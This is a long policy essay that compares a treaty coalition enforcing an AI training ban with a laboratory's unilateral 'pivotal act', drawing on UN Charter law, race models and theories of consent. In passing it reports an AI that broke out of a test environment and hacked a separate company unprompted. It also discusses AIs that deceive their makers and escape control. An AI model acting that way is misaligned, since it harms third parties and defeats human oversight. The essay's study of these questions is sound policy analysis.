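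The means in the first two rows are nearly the same, and some of the state's versions are worse. Critch imagined robots that would not directly harm anyone, whereas a military attack on a data centre might kill the people inside. But the treaty would usually oblige its members to try milder measures first, while a laboratory would have no such obligation.

The draft also does not fit neatly into Critch's categories. He objects to relying on "a single agent-like entity", whether a person, an institution or an AI, for the whole change. Much of the treaty works as a process, since each government would find and register the chips on its own territory. The Executive Council is more like a single agent, at least when its members agree. However, any one member could also strike alone, which would be a unilateral act allowed under a multilateral treaty.

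### Testing the steps

The definition of a pivotal act does concern effects, but it sets a higher standard than the argument acknowledges. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to people using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter there explained that a six-year delay would be enough if another plan could secure a good future provided humanity survived six more years. Otherwise, the delay would have to last until people solved the problem. So a coalition that stopped every defector for twenty years, then collapsed before anyone knew how to build a safe superintelligence, would not have carried out a pivotal act.

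The argument also assumes that the coalition stops every defector. In the July 2026 version of their agreement, Scher and colleagues say they believe it would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it today, though not necessarily if they did so later. A treaty that misses one secret project has failed and so is not a pivotal act, just as a laboratory whose AI goes wrong has not carried one out.

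This matters because a government choosing between the two can't be sure that either will succeed, so it has to compare how each could fail. If a treaty misses a secret data centre, the world faces the same danger as it would have without a treaty, perhaps some years later. A mistaken strike could also start a war. If a laboratory gives its AI a drastic task and the AI has the wrong goals, the laboratory may cause the catastrophe. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He considered that an improvement because he believed that, on the current course, AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who thought the danger was 10 per cent would find those odds appalling but might still support a treaty.

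The claim about force is true of the MIRI draft but not of every treaty. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also calls for strict enforcement, since some governments might be reckless enough to proceed. But the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has no provision for force. If trade benefits alone persuaded every state to comply, the world could reach the same result without attacking anyone, though few people who fear superintelligence would rely on that happening.

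A coalition that most governments joined willingly would also coerce fewer people than a laboratory acting alone. A laboratory that destroyed every other group's chips would be coercing the whole world, including people who would have agreed to stop if asked. The coalition would use force only against the governments that had not joined willingly. Those governments might not care about the difference, because their data centres would be destroyed either way.

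The argument is right that if a coalition ended the danger for good, it would have performed a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, but this proves little. "Unilateral" describes who acts and "pivotal" describes the result, so an act can be pivotal whether one group or a hundred governments carry it out. Similarly, two countries can merge through a vote or an invasion and end up with the same borders. A treaty and a laboratory's coup could therefore both be pivotal acts without being equally good or bad.

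The argument does show that someone who supports bombing a non-party's data centre cannot consistently condemn pivotal acts merely because they involve force against people who never agreed. Critch's posts give two other objections, which a definition by effect leaves out. The laboratory has to trust its AI, and its plan may make other groups race.

### Trusting an AI with the job

Yudkowsky holds that there are no weak pivotal acts, because any AI able to stop every other group from building a dangerous AI would be powerful enough to cause a disaster. Critch quotes this passage and agrees with it, but concludes that nobody should try to get the whole change from a single actor. He reads Yudkowsky as concluding that someone will have to try anyway.

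A laboratory that followed Yudkowsky's reasoning would give an AI permission to invade other people's property all over the world. Critch warns that the AI might be deceiving its makers, or have goals that differ from theirs in ways they do not understand. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks that nobody can really control AIs now and that control will get harder as they surpass people. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) cites the OpenAI incident in which AI broke out of a test environment through unknown security flaws and, without being asked to, hacked Hugging Face, a separate company. A laboratory planning a pivotal act would need an AI that could carry out a far larger attack and then stop where its makers wanted.

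A coalition could use satellites, inspectors, customs officers and, in the worst case, aircraft. These sometimes fail, and governments often misuse them, but a satellite has no goals of its own. For people who think the main danger is that AI will escape control, this is probably the most important difference between coalition enforcement and a unilateral pivotal act.

The commenter who told mesaoptimizer that a moratorium could be a pivotal act also thought existing tools would not sustain a moratorium for long enough. He wanted to build limited AIs to strengthen computer security and chip monitoring. A coalition that took this advice would have to trust its AIs too, although it could give them narrower tasks than "stop everyone else".

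The discussion of Critch's immune system shows how awkward this could become. Nobody in the thread knew how to define rogue AI behaviour well enough for a machine to detect it. An imprecise detector that acted quickly would shut down innocent people's computers, and one that waited until it was nearly certain could miss a rogue AI. A precise detector would fall behind newer AIs unless engineers kept updating it, and a hostile AI could then attack the engineers or their software. The engineer suggested having people review every alarm before the system acted. The MIRI draft mostly avoids the difficulty, because its limits on chips and arithmetic operations apply whether or not an AI is dangerous.

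### Secret plans and the race

Critch's other argument is that if a laboratory might use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware, its competitors have more to lose by coming second. The laboratory would want to keep the plan secret, since a warning would give its targets time to prepare or to strike first. But employees who change jobs could reveal it, and a rumour might cause more alarm than the plan itself.

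Supporters of a treaty gain from publicity because they want other governments to join and want defectors to know the consequences. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, describes its core as a joint system of AI regulation with China. Chinese officials can read the proposal and look for traps. They may not like it, but they have no reason to expect a surprise attack from the people who wrote it. Openness still leaves a risk that a government expecting a ban would rush to finish a large training run or hide chips before the ban took effect.

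*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models the worry about racing as a simple game. Two equally capable laboratories each decide whether to race or hold back. If neither races, both get 0. Any attempt to build a powerful AI has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −1 to both. If the attempt succeeds, the laboratory that builds the first safe AI gets *u*₁ and the other gets a smaller amount, *u*₂.

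In the version with a pivotal act, the first laboratory to succeed immediately stops the other. The world therefore takes the risk only once, even if both race. Since the laboratories are equally likely to win, each expects:

(1 − *p*) × (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 − *p*

In the version without a pivotal act, both laboratories finish their AIs, and the world is safe only if both are safe. Each laboratory then expects:

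(1 − *p*)² × (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 − [1 − (1 − *p*)²]

The post's author left the algebra to software and warned that he had not checked it carefully, but these payoffs are correct when worked out by hand. Suppose that winning is worth 1, that losing to a safe rival is worth 0.8 and that each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. One laboratory's payoffs are then:

| What the laboratories do | The winner stops the loser | Both carry on |
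|---|---|---|
| Both race | −0.24 | −0.70 |
| Only this laboratory races | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Only the rival races | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |

Both laboratories would be best off if neither raced. But if the winner stops the loser, a laboratory that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, with a payoff of −0.24 instead of −0.28, because its own attempt adds no danger and gives it an even chance of winning. This is true even if the laboratories want nearly the same things, as long as each slightly prefers to win. If both carry on, joining the race adds a second risk of catastrophe and lowers the payoff from −0.28 to −0.70, so a laboratory would hold back even if its rival raced.

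The model gives Critch only limited support, though. With these values for winning and losing, a plan for a pivotal act can turn mutual restraint into a race only if the chance of catastrophe is above 50 per cent. Between about 5 and 50 per cent, one laboratory races even without such a plan, while the other stands aside. The plan makes the second laboratory race too, but there is still only one attempt. Below about 5 per cent, both race with or without the plan, and the pivotal act makes the world safer by preventing a second attempt. If each attempt carries a 4 per cent risk, the total risk falls from 7.8 to 4 per cent. The model also keeps *p* fixed, whereas Critch's main fear is that laboratories in a race will cut corners, which would raise it.

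*Pause from Behind* analyses another race in which the winner takes control of the world, and a pause reduces the chance that the winner's AI goes rogue. It finds that, under certain conditions, the laboratory that is behind does best to pause, because it is likely to lose anyway and would rather survive. A commenter on Critch's second post doubted the link between intentions and racing for a different reason. Once a laboratory had a trustworthy AGI, it could ask the AGI whether to act alone or cooperate, so its earlier plans would matter little. That may be right once a laboratory has a trustworthy AGI, but rivals would have to decide how fast to race before they knew whether it had one.

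Neither race model includes a treaty, but one is easy to add to the two-laboratory game. When the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent, each laboratory needs only to be confident that the other is holding back, and inspections could provide this. At 20 per cent, the treaty would also need penalties, because a laboratory that raced alone would expect a payoff of 0.6, and confidence that its rival was holding back would make racing more tempting. If a coalition caught half of such attempts before they finished, it would have to impose a loss greater than 0.6 on each laboratory it caught to deter racing.

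### What to ask of any enforcer

Because the effect alone cannot separate a coalition from a laboratory that acts on its own, a comparison has to look at how each would use its power. Yudkowsky's questions about the emitters and Critch's worries about laboratories lead to five things to ask of either arrangement:

1. Who decides that a project must stop?
2. What rule do they apply, and could the people running the project have known it beforehand?
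3. Who consented to the rule, and what does it mean for those who did not?
4. Who can check the enforcer's decisions and make it pay for a wrong one?
5. How does the arrangement end, and could anyone end it if the enforcer wanted to continue?

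## Whether announced rules and consent make the difference

People who prefer a treaty to a laboratory's unilateral pivotal act usually argue that a treaty's rules are public and that governments consent to them. Yudkowsky relies mainly on the public rules. In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which explains how he can support a worldwide ban backed by military force and still condemn the attack.

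### Force that people can see coming

Yudkowsky begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that governments collect all taxes at gunpoint, since anyone who refuses to pay, refuses the fine and then tries to escape from jail will end up shot. Yudkowsky agrees that law rests on force, but he thinks it matters a great deal to taxpayers that they know they can pay and not get shot. In a well-run country, only a few licensed bodies use force, such as the national, state, county and city authorities, and ordinary people can learn the rules of each. Lawful force is therefore meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

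A rule can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. If a government publishes a rule where nobody reads it, people could predict its force but won't. People could understand a law against breathing, but they couldn't obey it. When people both can and do obey, the government never has to use force, which is what Yudkowsky hopes for from a ban on superintelligence. Most people would barely notice such a ban, since few of them plan to buy smuggled chips and build an illegal data centre for billions of dollars.

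He also argues that unlawful violence would fail. If somebody shut down 5 per cent of AI research, everyone would still die, only slightly later. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close his own laboratory, Google would replace him. This is a good argument about individual attackers, but it does not apply to a successful pivotal act, which would by definition stop every project at once. Only his argument about predictability applies to a laboratory that could do that.

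### The dispute over airstrikes

In a 2023 article for *TIME* magazine, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Opponents summarised this as a call for bombing data centres, and some said he wanted to use nuclear weapons. He calls both versions fabricated quotations. He meant that states should enforce an established ban against a defector, not that an individual should truck-bomb one data centre while all the others kept running.

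The charge about nuclear weapons had some basis. On a podcast earlier that year, he had imagined a world in which humanity survived and the United States and China had agreed to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of chips. He later withdrew the remark and apologised. The *TIME* article did urge nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, but he says he meant the risk that the target would retaliate. He now writes that a conventional missile would be enough to destroy any data centre and that nobody should break the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

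Other critics pointed out that international agreements normally bind only the states that sign them. Yudkowsky accepted this and called an alliance that declares that it intends to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary", but he thought a plan that needed every country's signature would be impossible.

He wants the threat stated plainly because an unclear one can start a war. His example is North Korea, which he says probably has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since it would know how that would end. He also cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took politely worded British warnings as a sign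 of weakness.

A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disputed this history. The commenter said that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing, and that the German embassy in London had supplied translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If the commenter is right, Hitler received the warning but did not believe it, so plainer wording might not have helped. An AI coalition could have the same trouble, since a government might well suspect a bluff if foreign powers threatened to bomb it for training a model of a size that dozens of companies had already trained.

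### Could a laboratory publish its terms?

A laboratory with a very powerful AI could announce that, from next January, it would disable any cluster that trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. Anyone could avoid this by staying below the limit, so by Yudkowsky's test the laboratory's force would be about as predictable and avoidable as the coalition's. "Burn all GPUs" fails the test because it destroys the chips of people who only use them for video games. The test therefore separates conditional from unconditional force, and either a state or a laboratory could use the conditional kind.

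In practice, a laboratory would probably keep quiet while its rivals could still stop it, for the reasons Critch gave. Once the laboratory was too strong to stop, an announcement would do it little harm and would leave it with fewer projects to attack.

The laboratory could also change its terms at any time, and people can plan around a rule only if they expect it to last. The MIRI draft is more stable because its Executive Council can amend the agreement only by consensus, but its Director-General could still lower a threshold overnight, for up to 30 days.

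On the number of people who may use force, the laboratory has the advantage. Yudkowsky wants violence to come from a short list of known sources, and a single laboratory is the shortest list possible. Under the MIRI draft, any member could attack a project on "credible evidence". Suppose a coalition had 20 members, and each had a 1 per cent chance in a given year of attacking an innocent project by mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

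1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 per cent a year.

If any attack needed the agreement of two particular governments, and their errors were independent, the chance that both made the same mistake would be 0.01 per cent. Governments that share intelligence would also share some errors, so the chance would be higher. The target could check its own training run against the limit, but it would have to guess what each of the 20 governments regarded as credible evidence of a breach.

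Predictable rules can be unjust. Yudkowsky gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest and gets little in return. The peasant can at least avoid a beating by complying, which Yudkowsky considers a real benefit even under a bad law. A coalition could announce that only its two founders may train large models and that it will bomb anyone else who tries. Everyone would know how to avoid being bombed, but most governments would still have good reason to object.

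One commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that this distinction matches the one between states and everyone else. Citing the English Civil War, he argued that Parliament was justified in using force against Charles I because it kept to norms that the king was breaking, and that its place in the existing government did not matter. He added that states often make exceptions to their own rules, for instance in choosing whom to prosecute.

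A commenter who lives in Russia gave a harsher example. He described a fraud law so broad that almost any business breaks it, and a law that makes it a crime to call the war in Ukraine a war. He wrote that such laws are meant to make everyone guilty of something, so that officials can punish whomever they choose and call it the rule of law. People under these laws know which few bodies might use force against them, but they cannot reliably avoid it. Under the MIRI draft, a government of this kind could be a member and decide for itself that it had credible evidence against a neighbour.

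These examples suggest that an enforcer is lawful when it follows rules that others already accept. Governments share a rule about using force against one another, and a coalition could easily break it.

### When the coalition would be breaking the law

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. Bombing a foreign data centre would plainly be a use of force. Lawyers disagree about cyberattacks, but many would count one that destroyed equipment as a bomb does. The article protects every state, including one that refuses to sign an AI treaty.

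One of the Charter's two main exceptions is Article 51, which lets states defend themselves, alone or together, "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but few accept it against a danger that may develop later. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the government doing it might have no wish to harm anyone. The coalition would have to argue that a possible superintelligence amounts to an attack on everyone, which would stretch the word "attack" far beyond its usual meaning.

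The other exception is Chapter VII, which gives the UN Security Council power to deal with threats to the peace. The steps are roughly these:

1. Under Article 39, the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists.
2. Under Article 40, it can first call for provisional measures that do not prejudge anyone's rights. It could, for instance, tell a government to pause a training run while inspectors looked into it.
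3. Under Article 41, it can order measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications.
4. Under Article 42, it can authorise military action if those measures have failed or if it considers that they would be inadequate.

The Council could therefore go straight to military action in an urgent case. Article 28 requires it to be able to function continuously, so it could meet on the first night of a three-day training run. The suspected state could attend and argue its case but not vote. It could not invoke the principle that the UN should stay out of domestic affairs, because Article 2(7) makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

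A Security Council decision needs the votes of nine of the 15 members and no veto from the five permanent ones: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Russia, for example, could veto any action against a Russian data centre or an ally's. The lawful route is therefore available only against states that no permanent member wants to protect.

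| Who uses force, and where | Position under the Charter |
|---|---|
| A government, against a hidden cluster on its own territory | No breach of Article 2(4); domestic law applies |
| Coalition members, against a non-party, with the Security Council's authorisation | Lawful |
| Coalition members, against a non-party, without it | Unlawful, unless they can show self-defence |
| Coalition members, against a member that accepted a clause on force | Disputed |
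| A company, against a data centre abroad | A crime in that country; if a government directs the company, that government breaks Article 2(4) |

Lawyers dispute the fourth case because they disagree about whether a state can consent to an attack years in advance. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent, since it gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But under Article 53 of the Charter, regional bodies need the Council's authorisation for enforcement action, so a group of states cannot authorise its own.

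The MIRI draft mentions an appeal to the Security Council as a possible step but does not require the Council's approval before an attack. A member that bombed a non-party under the draft without that approval would be in no better position under the UN Charter than if it had never signed an AI treaty. The other members' promise not to retaliate would help the attacker politically but would not make the attack lawful.

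Article 2(4) also creates a problem for Yudkowsky's advice to announce everything beforehand, because it prohibits threats as well as attacks. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it is an illegal threat. A coalition that published its conditions for an unauthorised strike would make its use of force more predictable, but publishing them would itself break the Charter. If it kept the conditions secret, it might avoid making a threat, but nobody would know how to avoid the attack.

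The Council can authorise states to act, but a laboratory has no comparable procedure. No law allows a company to destroy another company's computers in a foreign country, however clearly it has published its terms. The coalition can therefore act lawfully in some cases and the laboratory in almost none, but this favours the coalition only if it uses the Council's procedure.

### "Legitimate" and "consensual"

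Many people would simply call a treaty legitimate. Critch originally used the word in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, which referred to "legitimate global regulatory efforts". A commenter replied that it brought to mind a class of global managers who use it to attack whatever they dislike. A critic of a COVID test developed in 2020 might have said that it did not work, that it had side effects, that the American regulator had not approved it, or that the developer's boss had forbidden it. Saying that the test "isn't legitimate" blurs these claims, as though each implied the others.

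Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback on the post and changed the phrase to "global regulatory efforts from a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is clearer in that it refers to agreement, but it does not say who has to agree, or to what. The members of a price-fixing cartel also consent to work together, while their customers have no say. Two governments that bombed a third would be consensual actors in the same sense.

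The commenter's advice also applies to treaties. Someone who calls a coalition legitimate may mean that it follows the Charter, that its members joined freely, that the people it governs accept it, or that it would prevent a disaster. A coalition could meet any one of these standards and fail the others.

### Sovereigns by agreement and by conquest

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes compares a ruler chosen by agreement with a conqueror who threatens people until they submit. He sees only one difference, in the chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* (Standard Ebooks). People who choose a ruler do so because they fear one another, while people who submit to a conqueror fear the conqueror. Since both groups act from fear, he rejects the view that fear makes a promise void. If it did, nobody in any state would have a duty to obey. The ruler's powers are also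 the same in both cases, according to the SparkNotes study guide *Book II*.

The United States and China might sign an AI treaty because each feared what the other would build, which would resemble Hobbes's rule by agreement. A small country might sign later for fear that the coalition would bomb its data centre, which would resemble his rule by conquest. Hobbes would consider the small country's promise as binding as those of the great powers.

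Hobbes's view would also partly support a laboratory that took over the world. But Hobbes thinks a conqueror's right to rule comes from the promise of obedience that the defeated make in return for their lives, not from victory itself. If a laboratory secretly destroyed everyone's chips and never asked anyone to submit, it would have power but, on Hobbes's account, no authority. To gain authority, it would have to reveal itself and get people to promise obedience.

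The Scottish philosopher David Hume rejected the idea that government rests on promises. In his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he wrote that almost every government known to history began in usurpation, conquest or both, without any fair consent from the people. Some philosophers had argued that people silently consent to a government by staying in its country. Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship while asleep freely accepts the captain's authority by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

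Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but that very few governments had ever had it. He based the duty to obey on society's need for order to survive, and he thought people came to accept even a conqueror's family after enough time and habit. This weakens the complaint that a coalition lacks the consent of those it governs, since most existing states lack it too. But it gives the coalition little advantage over the laboratory, since both could claim to be preventing a disaster and people might get used to either.

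His ship analogy also fits a worldwide regime better than a country. People who dislike a country's laws can sometimes emigrate, but nobody could emigrate from a worldwide limit. People who never wanted anyone to build superintelligence also could not move out of reach of the danger that the limit is meant to prevent.

### What a treaty can ask of a state that never signed

Modern treaty law differs from Hobbes's view of promises made under threat. The main rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States has never ratified it, but American officials accept much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

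Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Parties that want to impose a duty on an outsider need the outsider to accept it expressly and in writing under Article 35. A treaty between the United States and China could not oblige India to stay below 10^24 FLOP without India's consent. The two countries could promise each other to stop selling chips to India, since that concerns only their own conduct. The MIRI draft treats any large unapproved run, wherever it takes place, as an attempt to build superintelligence. That clause can likewise set how members classify a non-party's project, but it cannot put the non-party in breach of any obligation.

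Article 38 also allows a treaty's rule to bind outsiders by becoming customary law. If nearly every state observed a limit on AI training for years and regarded it as legally binding, the limit might bind states that had never signed. But custom usually forms slowly, and lawyers generally accept that a state can escape the rule by objecting clearly from the start, which the state most likely to build a forbidden model is also the most likely to do.

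Article 52 of the Convention also voids any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles. Before the twentieth century, the law upheld peace treaties that victors imposed on the defeated. Now a treaty's validity depends on whether the threat was lawful. If the coalition told a small state to join or lose its data centres, the threat would probably violate the Charter unless the Security Council had authorised it, and the state could later treat its signature as void. Under Article 69, it could then ask the states that had threatened it to restore its former position as far as possible, perhaps by returning its chips.

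Article 52 mentions only force. Some governments at the drafting conference wanted it to include economic pressure, but they got only a separate declaration condemning the practice. If a state joined because it could not otherwise buy AI chips, its consent would therefore count as valid. The MIRI draft puts this kind of pressure on non-parties.

The clause on attacks could endanger the whole agreement. Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The prohibition on aggression is one of the most cited examples. If a court decided that the treaty licensed aggression against outsiders, Article 44 would not allow it to remove only that clause, so the inspections and the limits on training would be void too. The drafters could reduce this risk by requiring Security Council approval for attacks on non-parties,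 but any permanent member could then veto them.

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-member states follow the Charter's principles as far as necessary for peace and security. In 1945, the 51 founding members thus claimed a kind of authority over all other states, which is the closest parallel in modern law to what an AI coalition would claim. The article matters less today because nearly every state has joined.

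### Whose consent counts

The members of a treaty regime, the non-parties and the people who live under the regime could each give or withhold consent, though supporters of a treaty sometimes speak as though a regime either has consent or lacks it.

Members consent by joining, but under the MIRI draft the Executive Council could then amend the agreement without them. The Convention ordinarily protects a state from an amendment it has not accepted, but a treaty may provide otherwise, as the draft does. A small member would therefore be consenting in advance to rules that two other governments had not yet written. Joining the UN has a similar effect, since members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

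A state that refuses to sign an AI treaty has not consented to it, but that state has almost certainly joined the UN. North Korea, for example, has been a member since 1991. If the UN Security Council ordered all states to limit AI training, North Korea would have a legal duty to obey because it consented to the UN Charter when it joined. The Council did something comparable in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. An order from the coalition alone would not have this basis in consent.

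The people affected usually have no direct say. A government can consent to inspections on behalf of researchers who would then lose the right to work on more capable AI, and a dictator can refuse them on behalf of people who would be glad to see the data centre closed and who might die if somebody bombed it. Yudkowsky writes that surveys seem to show that most people think superintelligence is a terrible idea, though he gives no figures. Even a large majority might not settle the matter, because a ban would hurt some people more than others. One commenter remarked that without AI everyone reading the essay will be dead within a century, and that with it they might not be. Another wrote that AI might end social injustice, and that a ban would make its victims go on suffering to avoid a mere risk.

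Counting consent in this way does not always favour the coalition. Most plans for a pivotal act do not involve asking anyone, but a laboratory that held a vote on its plan in every country might have better evidence of popular support than a group of unelected governments. Even then, no state would have consented, and the people who voted against the plan could not avoid it.

### Risk imposed on people who never accepted it

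The best answer to a non-party that complains it never consented is that it hasn't asked for others' consent to the danger it creates. If a product endangers only customers who know the danger, Yudkowsky would by default leave the matter to them and the company. If it can kill people near the customer, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries may make different laws, and people can decide where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the world, he argues, governments have to deal with it together, and he puts superintelligence in this group.

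Suppose a project in North Korea had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. In a world of about 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives, of which about 260,000 are North Korean and the rest, more than 99 per cent, are in other countries. North Korea's government would keep most of the benefits of success, so even if it cared about its own citizens, it would have reason to accept a danger that would be appalling for the world as a whole. On this view, a coalition that stops the project protects billions of people from a decision they had no part in.

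Yudkowsky concludes only that such products call for "international negotiations and treaties". Attacking a state that has rejected the treaty needs a further argument. People impose small risks on one another all the time without consent, for example by driving past pedestrians. Large countries that burn coal impose serious risks on low-lying islands, but hardly anyone thinks that the islands may therefore bomb power stations. Supporters of enforcement would answer that extinction is far worse than these harms and that nobody could compensate its victims.

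That answer depends on how likely extinction is, and the non-party may sincerely disagree. If it thinks the chance is one in a billion, it will regard the attack as unprovoked. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the plan to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they have not committed. An AI limit is less arbitrary, since it prohibits a measurable act. But the attack would still come before any harm and would rest on the attackers' estimate of the danger.

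The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people forbid someone to do something merely because it might harm them, they must compensate that person for the resulting disadvantage. On this principle, a coalition could forbid a poor country to train large models only if it offered the country a fair share of the AI the limit still allowed. The MIRI draft leaves non-parties worse off by restricting their access to chips, partly to discourage countries from refusing to join.

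The other difficulty is that the argument from imposed risk does not depend on who does the enforcing. A laboratory could say that each of its rivals is endangering 8 billion people without their permission, and that it is stopping those rivals on everyone's behalf. If the risk alone justifies force, the laboratory has the same justification as the coalition. It might even have better evidence, since its staff may understand the danger better than a foreign ministry does.

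Ordinary moral judgments partly answer this. Most people would let any bystander grab the wheel from a drunk driver heading towards a crowd, but would not let that bystander set up permanent roadblocks and decide who may drive. A pressing danger can justify a single intervention by whoever is nearby, but lasting control over what other people may do seems to need some further authority. Both the coalition and the laboratory would need lasting control, because the halt has to continue for years. The coalition could at least look for that authority in the Charter and in its members' consent.

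A laboratory would also be creating the kind of risk it accused its rivals of creating, since its own AI might have the wrong goals and kill people who had never accepted that risk. A coalition would also endanger people without their consent, because its missiles could start a war, perhaps a nuclear one if the target was North Korea. Which danger is greater depends on how much one trusts the laboratory's AI.

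Non-parties could still accuse the coalition's leaders of hypocrisy. American and Chinese companies built the most advanced models without asking the rest of the world, and about 96 per cent of humanity lives outside the United States. The two governments would have a reasonable reply if they stopped their own companies first and accepted the limits they imposed on others, as the MIRI draft requires. A laboratory that destroyed its rivals' chips and kept its own AI running could not give that reply, and neither could a coalition that banned large training runs everywhere else while its members built a superintelligence together.

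## Who can hold the enforcers to account

A coalition that limited its own companies as strictly as everyone else's could still bomb the wrong data centre. Its members might misread a satellite image or trust a lying informant, or one of them might invent evidence to get a rival's chips destroyed. Announcing the rules beforehand would not correct this. Someone would have to investigate the attack and hold the attackers responsible.

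### What accountability requires

To judge and penalise an enforcer, outsiders need a standard and information about what it has done. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add that both sides must accept the standard and the outsiders' right to apply it.

On this view, a unilateral military strike is coercion rather than accountability because there is no judge whom both sides accept, though politicians often describe strikes as holding a government accountable. Accountability also differs from checks and balances, which stop an abuse before it happens. In the United States, the president's veto is a check on Congress, while impeachment holds officials to account afterwards. The MIRI draft's rule that Washington and Beijing must both agree to an inspection is a check. The Executive Council's review of an attack would count as accountability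 only if a finding against the attacker could hurt it.

An enforcer can have every right to act without being accountable to anyone. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, gives the example of Hobbes's sovereign, whom the people authorise but cannot call to account. He also points out that a judge with no power over the accused is useless. Stalin was formally an agent of the Soviet parliament, the Supreme Soviet, but a member who demanded an explanation from him would soon have been killed. Similarly, a parliament could summon the director of a laboratory that controlled a superintelligence, but it would have no more power over the laboratory than the Supreme Soviet had over Stalin.

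People also disagree about who should judge the enforcers. Grant and Keohane describe one view on which the powerful should answer to those who gave them their power, and another on which they should answer to those their decisions affect. These groups are mostly the same people in a democracy but often differ internationally, so an AI coalition could be fully accountable to its members without being accountable to the people living beside a data centre it had bombed.

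| Enforcer | Standard | Who could learn the facts | Judge | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, before it acts | Domestic law | Its government; staff who leave | Courts at home | Fines, prison or closure |
| Laboratory, after a successful pivotal act | Its own announcements, if any | People it chooses to tell | Nobody it must obey | None it could not resist |
| Great power acting alone | UN Charter and its own constitution | Its legislature and press; foreign intelligence services | Its voters; the Security Council, where it may have a veto | Lost elections or reputation |
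| Weaker state acting alone | The same | The same | Security Council, lenders and stronger states | Sanctions or loss of aid |
| MIRI coalition | The draft's conditions on force | Members and inspectors | Executive Council | Loss of the other members' promise not to retaliate |

Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or undemocratic states. Governments control these organisations' budgets and can remove their leaders, as the United States did when it denied Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term as UN Secretary-General. The coalition's Director-General would face similar pressure from the strong states, but those states would remain as free as before.

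In 2005 Grant and Keohane could name one major exception, the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels can rule against any member. The United States has since blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. A government that loses a ruling can now stall it by appealing, because the appeal body has no judges.

The UN Security Council can make an attack lawful, but Keohane finds little accountability in the Council either. No court reviews its decisions. Countries that contribute troops have no vote on how to use them unless they hold a seat, and states that fight with the Council's permission have often sent it only perfunctory reports. A coalition that the Council authorised to destroy a data centre might never have to explain how it used that authority.

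### Putting a price on bad evidence

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, proposed a way to change this. Allen Buchanan is an American philosopher. He and Keohane were writing about preventive force, meaning military action against a harm that is neither happening nor about to happen, and most attacks on a data centre would fall under this description. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

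1. A state that wants to attack signs a contract with a diverse group of other states as a condition of getting permission.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to let an impartial body evaluate the attack afterwards.
3. If the Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own procedures before and after the use of force.
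4. After an attack, the impartial body examines whether each side's statements were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
5. Depending on the findings, either the states that attacked or the states that opposed them face sanctions.

Opponents of an attack currently face no penalty if they turn out to be wrong. Under this scheme, a government that protected an ally by vetoing action would risk a penalty if the ally's project proved as dangerous as the accusers had said.

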